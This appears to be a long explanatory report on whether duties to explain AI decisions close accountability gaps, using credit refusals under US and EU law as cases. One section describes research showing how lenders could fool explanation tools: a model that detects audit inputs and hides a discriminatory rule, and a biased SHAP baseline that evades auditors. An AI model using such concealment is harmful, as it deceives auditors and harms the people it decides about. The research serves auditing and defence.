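# Whether explainability requirements can close accountability gaps for AI harms

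## What accountability requires and what explanations supply

An explainability requirement is a legal duty to explain how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works or why it produced a particular output. The idea has wide support. A 2019 survey, cited in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), found that 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. Many supporters hope that explanations will close accountability gaps, in which someone should answer or pay for a harm but the law cannot make anyone do either. Whether explanations can do this depends on what a harmed person has to prove and how much of that proof an explanation contains.

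### What a harmed person has to prove

Suppose Ruth, who runs a bakery, asks a bank for £18,000 to replace her delivery van. The bank scores applications with an AI model. Ruth's credit file contains a stranger's unpaid debt, the model rates her a bad risk, and the bank turns her down. Without a van, she loses her contract with a hotel.

To win compensation, Ruth must show that the bank, the firm that built the model or the agency that kept her file had a legal duty to take care over people in her position. She must also show a breach of that duty. In a claim about an unsafe product, she would instead show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Next she must show causation, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. If Ruth earned too little for the loan anyway, the stranger's debt made no difference and her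 claim fails. Finally, she must show damage, in her case the lost hotel contract. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists the same elements for negligence, the basis of many civil claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States.

Ruth knows none of this history. All she has is a letter of refusal.

Besides money, Ruth may want the bank to tell someone with the power to act what happened. That would be accountability, which means having to answer for an outcome to someone who can judge the answer and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, but in practice either can exist without the other. A regulator could get a full account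 from the bank and fine it without Ruth receiving any money. The bank could also settle with her without admitting anything.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question it, judge it and sometimes punish it. Someone therefore has to decide who answers to whom, for what and under which circumstances. An explanation provides material for that exchange, but it can't hold anyone accountable if no forum exists. O'Shaughnessy describes how this arrangement fails when only developers use explanation tools, because the same company produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it.

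Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, acted voluntarily and could foresee the consequences. Blame is fair only if the person also fell short of a moral duty. The bank's model can cause Ruth's refusal, but it is neither a legal person nor, on their account, a moral agent, so it cannot owe her a duty. The clerk who signed the letter is also a cause, and is easy to blame. The clerk could become what Porter and colleagues call a "liability sink", an individual who absorbs liability that should fairly be shared among the organisations behind a system.

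### Where accountability gaps come from

Of the sources of accountability gaps, explainability requirements most directly address opacity. Most current AI systems learn from data through a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and no programmer writes down the resulting rule. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, writes that looking inside such a system rarely helps because it performs too many operations for anyone to survey and the individual operations are hard to interpret. Ruth can be just as ignorant about a very simple model if the vendor keeps it secret.

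Another source is the number of contributors. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". She noted that no one person makes all the decisions when a company builds software, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail too. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the problem for machine learning. Some people choose the data and turn a business problem into a task for a model. Others choose the type of model, train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and still others monitor it after release. Many teams also start from a model that a large company trained for general use, so that company's staff are contributors too. An explanation of why the model marked Ruth down would identify the debt, but not who let it into her file or whether the vendor or the bank should have checked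 for mix-ups. Cooper and colleagues think that people can trace such chains with enough technical effort, but that an interpretable model, however useful, is not enough to identify the people who should answer.

Nissenbaum's other three barriers have more to do with excuses: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that its engineers know to be 94 per cent accurate. When it misses a tumour, the engineers can truthfully say that it is performing exactly as expected, but that doesn't help the patient. They could make this excuse even if everyone involved had full information about the system.

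Accountability is also hard to assign when nobody foresaw a system's behaviour. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they knew about and could control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the device will do. The operator is responsible for using it within that specification, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from it. This division no longer works when machines keep learning after delivery. His best example is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the failure because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, and a system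 that learns by trial and error cannot avoid errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be held responsible.

This argument works better for blame than for payment, since legislators can require someone to pay for harm they did not foresee. Matthias mostly treats the two together, yet he concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Porter and colleagues report a similar reply from other philosophers, who trace responsibility back to the people who chose to risk deploying an unpredictable system. The difficulty for explainability is that finding out afterwards why the lift skipped the 34th floor does not show that anyone could have known beforehand. If the cause is bizarre enough, the explanation might even help the manufacturer argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

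The remaining source is interaction between systems. For example, the bank's fraud filter might hold Ruth's application for a day, and the credit model might have learned to treat held applications as risky. Each program would be doing what its makers intended, and an explanation of either one alone would show nothing unusual. Emergent behaviour comes from parts interacting and is not found in any part alone. Porter and colleagues cite it as a case where harm can follow even though nobody in charge of the system did anything wrong.

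### Four kinds of account

"Explanation" can mean several things, which are useful for proving different points. A system explanation describes how a system works in general, while a decision explanation gives the reasons for one output. An event log is a timed record of inputs, outputs and who did what. A justification gives reasons a decision was acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it.

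| Kind of account | What it might contain in Ruth's case | Legal element it could help prove |
|---|---|---|
| System explanation | The model relies heavily on credit files, and nobody tests the files for mix-ups | Breach or defect |
| Decision explanation | The unpaid debt pushed her score below the cut-off | Causation |
| Event log | The agency added the debt in March; no employee opened her application | Causation and breach, with the names of those who acted |
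| Justification | The bank's reasons for thinking the refusal acceptable | Breach, if the reasons fall short of the legal standard |

Damage is missing from the last column because Ruth proves it from her own accounts. Duty is missing because it comes from statutes, contracts and earlier judgments, though a system explanation or log may show which organisation had the role that carries the duty.

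*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017), a report by a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, notes that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions. A doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons when a patient sues, but nobody can reconstruct an AI system's decision if its designers chose to delete the data. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance to keep the record.

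Decision explanations raise the harder technical problem because most are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the output rather than reading them from the model's own workings. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes the two best-known methods. One of them, LIME, takes a refused applicant and builds a simple linear model that would also have refused that applicant, then uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. But the simple model matches the original only near that applicant, as a straight line touching a curve matches it only near that point, so weights that fit one applicant will not fit the next.

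The other method, SHAP, is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each input a share of the output. Its arithmetic comes from game theory, and Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs her $10, and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob books first, it costs him $15, and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob a share of (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50 of the $20 fare. With income and debts in place of Alice and Bob, and a credit score in place of the fare, the same calculation lists each factor's contribution. The list is one reasonable way of dividing up the score, but it does not record how the model arrived at it.

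Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a way to check such accounts. An explanation is faithful around an input if the prediction it would lead one to expect matches the system's actual prediction, both for that input and after small changes to it. An auditor can therefore measure how often an explanation method is faithful and find the cases where it fails. In Ruth's case, the obvious change is to delete the stranger's debt and run the bank's model again. If her score then clears the cut-off, she has shown something close to but-for causation, at least for the model's part in the decision. The bank might still say that a human reviewer would have refused her on other grounds.

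Babic and colleagues prefer justifications because these avoid the question of faithfulness. They separate motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to supply motivating reasons but usually fail, and that people affected by an automated decision should have a right to normative reasons instead. They compare this with an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what the judge was thinking.

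The comparison holds for some claims. If Ruth complains that no competent lender would have refused her, a court needs to examine the bank's best reasons. The comparison fails where the law forbids a particular motive. If the model had lowered Ruth's score because of her ethnicity, a respectable reason that the bank assembled later would be no defence to a discrimination claim, and she would need to know what had actually lowered the score. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal.

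### The case for requiring explanations

Doshi-Velez and colleagues base their case on what the law already expects of people. A useful explanation, they argue, answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. People generally owe such answers when a decision has affected somebody else, when knowing about an error would allow someone to act on it, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. Ruth, who has never missed a payment, meets all three conditions. If a human loan officer would have had to explain the decision to her, the bank should have to do the same when it uses software, so that decision-makers can't use AI systems to avoid giving reasons.

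They also think the demand is realistic. An examiner can vary a model's inputs and watch its outputs without exposing the vendor's trade secrets. This doesn't require following the flow of bits through the model, just as a court doesn't have to follow signals through a loan officer's neurons. In one respect machines can provide better evidence than people, since they can store their inputs and outputs exactly and aren't subject to social pressure to change their account afterwards.

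Explanations can also support human control. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) opposes a general principle of explainability but describes its purpose in these terms. A person who knows which considerations led to an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, so it makes sense to hold that person responsible. Explanations on demand would not be enough, because someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn of the mistake and so may never ask. A loan officer who sees the reasons at the time can catch the mistake before it causes harm.

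Robbins concludes that an explanation that serves control should go to the person using the system, since only someone with the right training can tell whether, say, a given debt-to-income ratio justifies a refusal. This matters for Ruth because a law could give loan officers excellent explanations and leave applicants with nothing they could take to a lawyer.

Buijsman argues that an AI system is usually one part of a sociotechnical system, meaning software together with the people, organisations and rules around it, and that the accuracy of the part is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole. He is answering critics who think accuracy is enough, and that if a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, insisting on reasons only leads to more deaths or higher costs. He cites an experiment in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone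 and 53.9 per cent of the time with the help of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they mostly kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85 per cent accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because the better assistant made them lazier.

These results weaken the claim that only accuracy matters, but they do not show that explanations would have fixed the problem. Buijsman grants that current explanations of AI outputs typically fall short of what he wants from them. He proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if an opaque system helped them reach it.

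### What a requirement costs and where it fails

Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that building an explanation system takes engineering effort, which large firms can manage more easily than small ones, and that a company may give up a more accurate model for one it can defend. Few people would want explanations from a product as simple as a toaster. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault, so the defendant's reasons are irrelevant. Statistical evidence can sometimes be used instead of an explanation. It might show that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal, although it cannot settle who was to blame for any one refusal.

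Their optimism about feasibility is a reasoned forecast from 2017, and it depends on knowing in advance which terms matter. Income and age are easy to test if somebody recorded them. But litigation often depends on a factor that nobody thought to record, and pixels and free text are not labelled with human concepts. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce the "principal factors" behind a large language model's outputs. Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue more generally that explainability should not become a legal requirement unless it meets standards that current methods often miss and possibly cannot meet.

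Robbins objects instead that the duty to explain is misplaced. We ask people to explain harmful decisions, not everything they do, and he thinks the same should apply to machines. When a bank's software freezes a credit card on suspicion of fraud, the customer can confirm the purchase and needs no explanation. For serious decisions he sees a catch-22. A human can judge an explanation only by knowing which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. But knowing the acceptable considerations doesn't make machine learning unnecessary. Babic and colleagues point out that a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores and still not know how best to combine them, and machine learning is well suited to finding the best weights. Robbins's point about judging explanations still holds, and it applies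 to courts as much as to loan officers, because an explanation is evidence of a breach only where there is already a standard to judge it by.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions, put to each of the cases below, test how far an explanation could have closed the gap.

1. Was opacity the obstacle? For Ruth it was, at least to begin with, because she did not know about the debt. Where everyone already understands how a harm came about and still nobody has to answer for it, a better explanation adds little.

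2. Was the explanation accurate? It has to match what the system did in the instance that caused the harm. A post-hoc method that wrongly put Ruth's refusal down to her income would probably persuade her to drop a good claim.

3. Could the harmed person obtain and use it? The bank might have a faithful explanation on file and refuse to release it, or release it in terms that only a credit analyst could assess, for a fee larger than Ruth's loss.

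4. Did it point to someone with a legal duty? Learning about the stranger's debt leads Ruth to the credit agency. Whether she gets any further depends on whether some law obliges the agency to keep her file accurate.

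## Credit refusals in the United States and the duty to give reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating on grounds such as sex and marital status, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets the detailed rules, which are called Regulation B.

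Lawmakers hoped that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves, according to a 1976 Senate report quoted by O'Shaughnessy. They also hoped to educate borrowers, who could then improve their credit or get a mistake corrected. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers the agencies that keep credit files and the lenders that use them, also requires explanations, although *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) calls ECOA the only binding American rule on explainability. Under the FCRA, a lender that relied on a credit score when refusing a consumer must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. Those factors explain the score, and ECOA separately requires reasons for the refusal.

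### What a refusal letter must contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to reply. Neither "you did not meet our internal standards" nor "your score was too low" is a sufficient reason.

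The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give every principal reason. There is no fixed number, but the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Where a computer scores the application and a person then reviews it, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If her score fell between passing and failing and the reviewer then turned her down, the reasons must come from both stages.

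The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, one of which lists 23 reasons and a box marked "other". A lender must state its actual reason rather than tick the closest one listed. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would lead the applicant to look for the wrong documents.

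The rule requires much less detail about how each factor worked. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, or "age of automobile" even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The letter is therefore a very thin decision explanation that lists what counted against her without giving amounts or explaining why.

### What a borrower can do with the letter

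Even a brief explanation can be enough to help a borrower find and challenge an error. Suppose Ruth lived in Ohio and wanted the van for private use. The bank's refusal letter would have to mention the stranger's unpaid debt, probably as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". It would also have to name the credit agency that supplied her file and tell her that she had 60 days to request a free copy and a right to dispute any inaccuracies. The sample letters state that the agency "played no part in our decision", so Ruth would have to compare the bank's reason with the agency's record herself.

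The FCRA requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports as accurate as possible and to investigate disputed entries, normally within 30 days. Consumers can sue an agency that negligently fails to do so. Ruth probably has no such claim against the bank. It told her truthfully which factors it had scored, and ECOA does not make it liable merely because one of them rested on someone else's debt. If the bank had given false reasons, she could have sued it under ECOA. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) gives the time limit for such suits as five years.

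If the bank treats the van as a business purchase, Ruth may get less help. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the ECOA's notice requirements cover both businesses and consumers, while the FCRA's apply only to consumer transactions. The CFPB's sample letter for business loans lists reasons such as "slow or past due in trade or loan payments" but has no space for the name of a credit agency. A baker who has never paid late could get that letter and not know whom to contact.

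PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the rights of a borrower refused over her rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. If it came from a credit agency, she can get a free copy and dispute it. If it came from another outside source, such as the landlord, the sample letter includes only a right to request "the nature of this information" in writing.

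People disagree about how much these letters help in practice. O'Shaughnessy cites analysts who find that borrowers can rarely act on them, but also an officer at one lender who thinks they make the people who build the models more careful, because those people have to ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling the world which variables they use. If the officer is right, part of the benefit comes before anyone applies for a loan, and a count of successful complaints would not include it.

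### Complex models and the state of the law in late 2026

To comply with Regulation B, a lender must know why it refused someone credit. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the authorities that enforce the law, the CFPB considered lenders whose models were too complex for them to know this. It concluded that the duty to give reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender can't use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

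In a 2022 endnote, the CFPB wrote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist if the reasons on it did not accurately and specifically match their own.

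Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The agency's leadership objected to guidance in general, arguing that much of it imposed costs without going through the proper rule-making procedure, and did not criticise the two circulars specifically. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that the agency should not enforce or rely on any of the documents during its review. The CFPB has since replaced the text of the 2023 circular on its website with a note that the content has been archived.

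The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but kept the duty to give reasons. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three major changes, which concern unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The withdrawal therefore has less legal effect than it might seem to. The 2022 circular's conclusion was based on the wording of the statute and the regulation, which contain no exception for complicated models, and a judge could reach the same conclusion from that wording today. Losing the endnote on post-hoc methods matters more, because nothing in the regulation specifically requires lenders to validate post-hoc explanations. O'Shaughnessy reports that several analysts think many of these methods can comply. Chung and colleagues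 read the rule as excluding any black-box system whose main factors nobody can isolate. Both views are compatible with the text, and they differ mainly over how often the methods identify the factors correctly.

Enforcement has weakened more clearly. The CFPB announced in the withdrawal notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers. At least one state is going further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct errors. Under these rules, Ruth would see the stranger's debt without having to order her file.

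### How a lender works out the principal reasons

Requiring a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal assumes that those reasons exist and that the lender can find them. When the lender uses a scoring system, somebody has to calculate the reasons, and the result depends on a choice of how to calculate them that the applicant never sees.

Take a lender that scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who gets at least 10 points:

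score = 4 × income (in $10,000s) − 3 × late payments − 2 × recent enquiries

An enquiry is a lender's check of a credit applicant's file. Carla earns $40,000, has made two late payments and has four recent enquiries. Her score is 16 − 6 − 8 = 2, so the lender refuses her.

The lender now has to tell the applicant why it refused her. Every part of the formula affected her score, so the lender needs something to compare her with. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

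Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000 and has one late payment and three credit enquiries, while the average applicant just above the pass mark earns $45,000 and has one late payment and one enquiry.

| Factor | Carla's points | Average applicant's points | Carla's shortfall | Points just above the pass mark | Carla's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 24 | −8 | 18 | −2 |
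| Late payments | −6 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Recent enquiries | −8 | −6 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Total | 2 | 15 | −13 | 13 | −11 |

If the lender compares Carla with the average applicant, her main problem is her income, and a refusal letter giving that reason would suggest that she needs a better-paid job. If it compares her with people who only just got a loan, her main problem is her credit enquiries, and income comes last. A letter based on that comparison would suggest that she should stop applying for credit for a while.

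Both calculations are correct, and in each the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between Carla's score and the comparison group's score. They differ because one shows why she did worse than most applicants, while the other shows why she did worse than people who barely passed.

SHAP would give the same result. In the taxi example it had to average over the possible orders, but Carla's formula adds its three parts together, so changing her income by a given amount moves the score equally whatever her other answers are. The order therefore makes no difference, and SHAP's result for each factor is its weight multiplied by the difference between Carla's value and the comparison group's average. For income that is 4 × (4 − 6) = −8, as in the table. SHAP's users call the comparison group the baseline or background, and they have to choose it themselves because the method's arithmetic does not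 determine it.

With only three factors, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all of them. It can't do this with 200 factors, so the baseline helps determine which three or four the lender includes in the letter and which ones the applicant never hears about.

Neither baseline shows whether Carla would have got the loan if some entry had been different, which is the but-for question. Suppose both late payments belong to a stranger. They rank second in each calculation, so either letter could properly list them. But deleting them raises Carla's score only to 8, and the lender would still have refused her. If all four enquiries were false instead, deleting them would raise her score to 10, the passing score, even though the first calculation ranks enquiries last. A claimant who relied on the ranking in her letter could therefore sue over an error that made no difference to the decision.

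Carla could settle the question by rerunning the score with the disputed entry corrected, but she would need the lender's formula, and Regulation B does not require lenders to disclose it.

### Explanations from a party with something to hide

The lender discussed so far was honest and only had to choose between two defensible explanations for a refusal. A lender facing a discrimination claim has an incentive to choose the explanation that best supports its defense, and a complex model gives it more explanations to choose from.

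*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations do not serve their purpose when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. When the researchers compared explanation methods on the same decisions, the methods often disagreed, and a single method could give different answers depending on its settings. For a complex model, there is usually no agreed correct explanation to check these answers against. A lender can therefore generate several explanations, keep the one that suits it and defend it as the output of a standard tool.

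Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, carried out a version of the baseline trick. They imagined a company under audit because its model treats two groups differently. The company leaves the model unchanged but selects the sample of people that SHAP uses as its baseline so that the sensitive characteristic appears to matter less. The sample must resemble the full data closely enough to pass the auditor's statistical tests. In their experiments, the attack went undetected and cut the share that SHAP attributed to the sensitive characteristic by up to 90 per cent.

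Developers can also build the deception into the model, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP both feed the model many altered copies of a person's data and measure how the output changes. Many of these copies are combinations that no real applicant would have, such as a teenager with 30 years in the same job. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the copies from real people. Their system applied a discriminatory rule when the detector recognised a real person and switched to a harmless one when it recognised an altered copy. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes until the test was over.

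The experiments used records of 1,000 German loan applicants, 6,172 American criminal defendants and 1,994 American communities. In the loan data, the discriminatory rule depended entirely on gender, and the harmless rule on the size of the loan payments relative to income. Without the disguise, both LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive characteristic as the most important factor. With it, LIME generally ranked a harmless factor first. The disguise worked less well on SHAP, because SHAP has to divide the whole score among the factors and often still assigned part of it to the sensitive characteristic, though it ranked that characteristic lower.

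These experiments show what a dishonest lender could do, but they are not evidence that any lender has done it. The two kinds of deception carry different risks for the lender. Slack and colleagues' disguise needs a detector and a second rule, and anyone who found them in the code would have strong evidence of intent. Choosing a convenient baseline leaves hardly any trace, and the lender can say that it followed the official commentary, which would be true in Carla's case.

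An auditor with access to the model could run a better test by changing only the gender on real applications and comparing the results. The altered applications would still look like those of real people, so the detector would probably let the discriminatory rule operate, and the auditor would see it. But Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who can examine the model this thoroughly has little need for the lender's explanations. Refused applicants can't run such tests, and whether courts will order a company to open its software is a separate dispute.

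### Models that anyone can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it describes. If it were, it would do everything the model does, and the lender could use it in place of the model. Chung and colleagues make the same point about complete explanations. An explanation that isn't completely faithful is wrong for some applicants, and an applicant can't tell from her refusal letter whether she is one of them.

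Rudin disputes the usual objection that opaque models predict better. She argues that for data in meaningful columns, such as incomes and payment histories, careful work usually makes a simple model about as accurate. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a short list of rules using age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that American courts use. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model of loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

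Her argument suits credit well because the data are mostly numbers with obvious meanings, and a lender loses little by giving up a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy to avoid a lawsuit. O'Shaughnessy finds that Regulation B has already pushed lenders towards more interpretable models for their main decisions and created a market for tools designed to comply with it. The argument would be harder to make for a model that reads X-rays, because its inputs are millions of pixels.

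Carla's lender already follows Rudin's advice. Its formula fits on one line, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. There is no approximation to validate, and anyone who read the code would see a hidden rule for real applicants. Someone must still choose a baseline, though, because the question "what was the main reason?" requires one however simple the model is. Carla's refusal had a different main reason under each of two baselines.

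A readable model allows a better kind of answer. Carla can see from the formula that she needed eight more points. She would have passed with another $20,000 of income, with no recent enquiries, or with no late payments and one fewer enquiry. This list doesn't depend on a comparison group, and for any entry she wants to dispute, it shows whether she would have passed but for that entry.

The lender doesn't have to show Carla any of the formula. Her letter can list only "income", "late payments" and "number of recent enquiries", just as it could if the lender used a neural network. The benefits of Rudin's proposal go first to the lender and to any regulator that asks for the formula. They would reach borrowers only if the law also required lenders to disclose the formula, or at least to show applicants which changes would have reversed the decision. Under either requirement, competitors could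 copy the formula and some applicants would learn to game it, though lenders could limit both problems by answering questions about one application at a time.

### Discrimination that no single letter can show

Congress also wanted to discourage discrimination by requiring lenders to give reasons. The controversy over Apple's credit card in 2019 tested how far reasons can help with that. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. By his account, Apple's staff could tell them only that the algorithm had decided. Other couples reported similar differences, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

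The duty to give reasons applies to "adverse actions", which include refusing an application or a request for a higher limit. A low starting limit on a card that the customer accepts generally doesn't count, so a woman who noticed that her husband had been offered far more might have had no right to an explanation.

The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that the bank, when asked about the people who had complained, could identify the factors behind each decision, including credit scores, debts, income, missed payments and use of existing credit. Lenders assess each spouse's own credit history, though many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same limit. Someone who has always used a card on her partner's account may have little history of her own.

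Those explanations dealt with the individual complaints, but they couldn't show that the bank treated women fairly. To check that, the department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied for the card. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

The department needed the larger analysis because a lender can give accurate reasons and still discriminate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 80 in each group would repay it. The lender refuses 20 men and 40 women, all because of short employment histories, and sends each of them a letter that accurately states this reason. None of the women can tell from her letter that the lender refused twice as many women as men, or that it had refused at least 20 women who would have repaid. Only someone who can compare all 200 applications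 and knows each applicant's sex can see the pattern, and American lenders generally may not ask about sex outside mortgage lending.

A letter can occasionally reveal discrimination, for instance if a lender gives "marital status" as a reason. More often the factor will be a proxy, an apparently neutral fact that tracks a protected characteristic. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the rent and employment records lenders use can be proxies. The CFPB's own sample reasons include "length of employment", which gives an applicant no cause to suspect discrimination.

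The group analysis has the opposite weakness. It can't establish why the lender refused any particular woman, who might also have been refused under a fair rule. Someone seeking compensation may need both kinds of evidence, but the duty to give reasons supplies only the kind about individual refusals.

Federal agencies have recently stopped supporting disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice that harms a protected group without a good business justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The CFPB's April 2026 amendments removed this test from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise such claims (*12 CFR Part 1002*). According to Husch Blackwell, the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission,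 which also polices lenders, has stopped pursuing these claims too. On the CFPB's reading, the 40 women in the example would have no claim under ECOA unless they could prove that the lender meant to treat them differently.

Courts may not accept that reading. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second such challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the changes stand, the letters will matter more in federal lending law, because people who suspect discrimination will have to prove intent and will have little else from the lender to start with.

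## The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

European law lets a person affected by an automated decision ask how it worked, in lending or any other field, whereas American law requires lenders to list their reasons for a refusal.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which people have explicitly consented. In those two cases, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

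Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitled people to an explanation of decisions about them. As Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the binding articles required only a general description of the system. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that the answer mattered much, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. They put more hope in duties that apply before anyone suffers harm, such as impact assessments.

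### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk.

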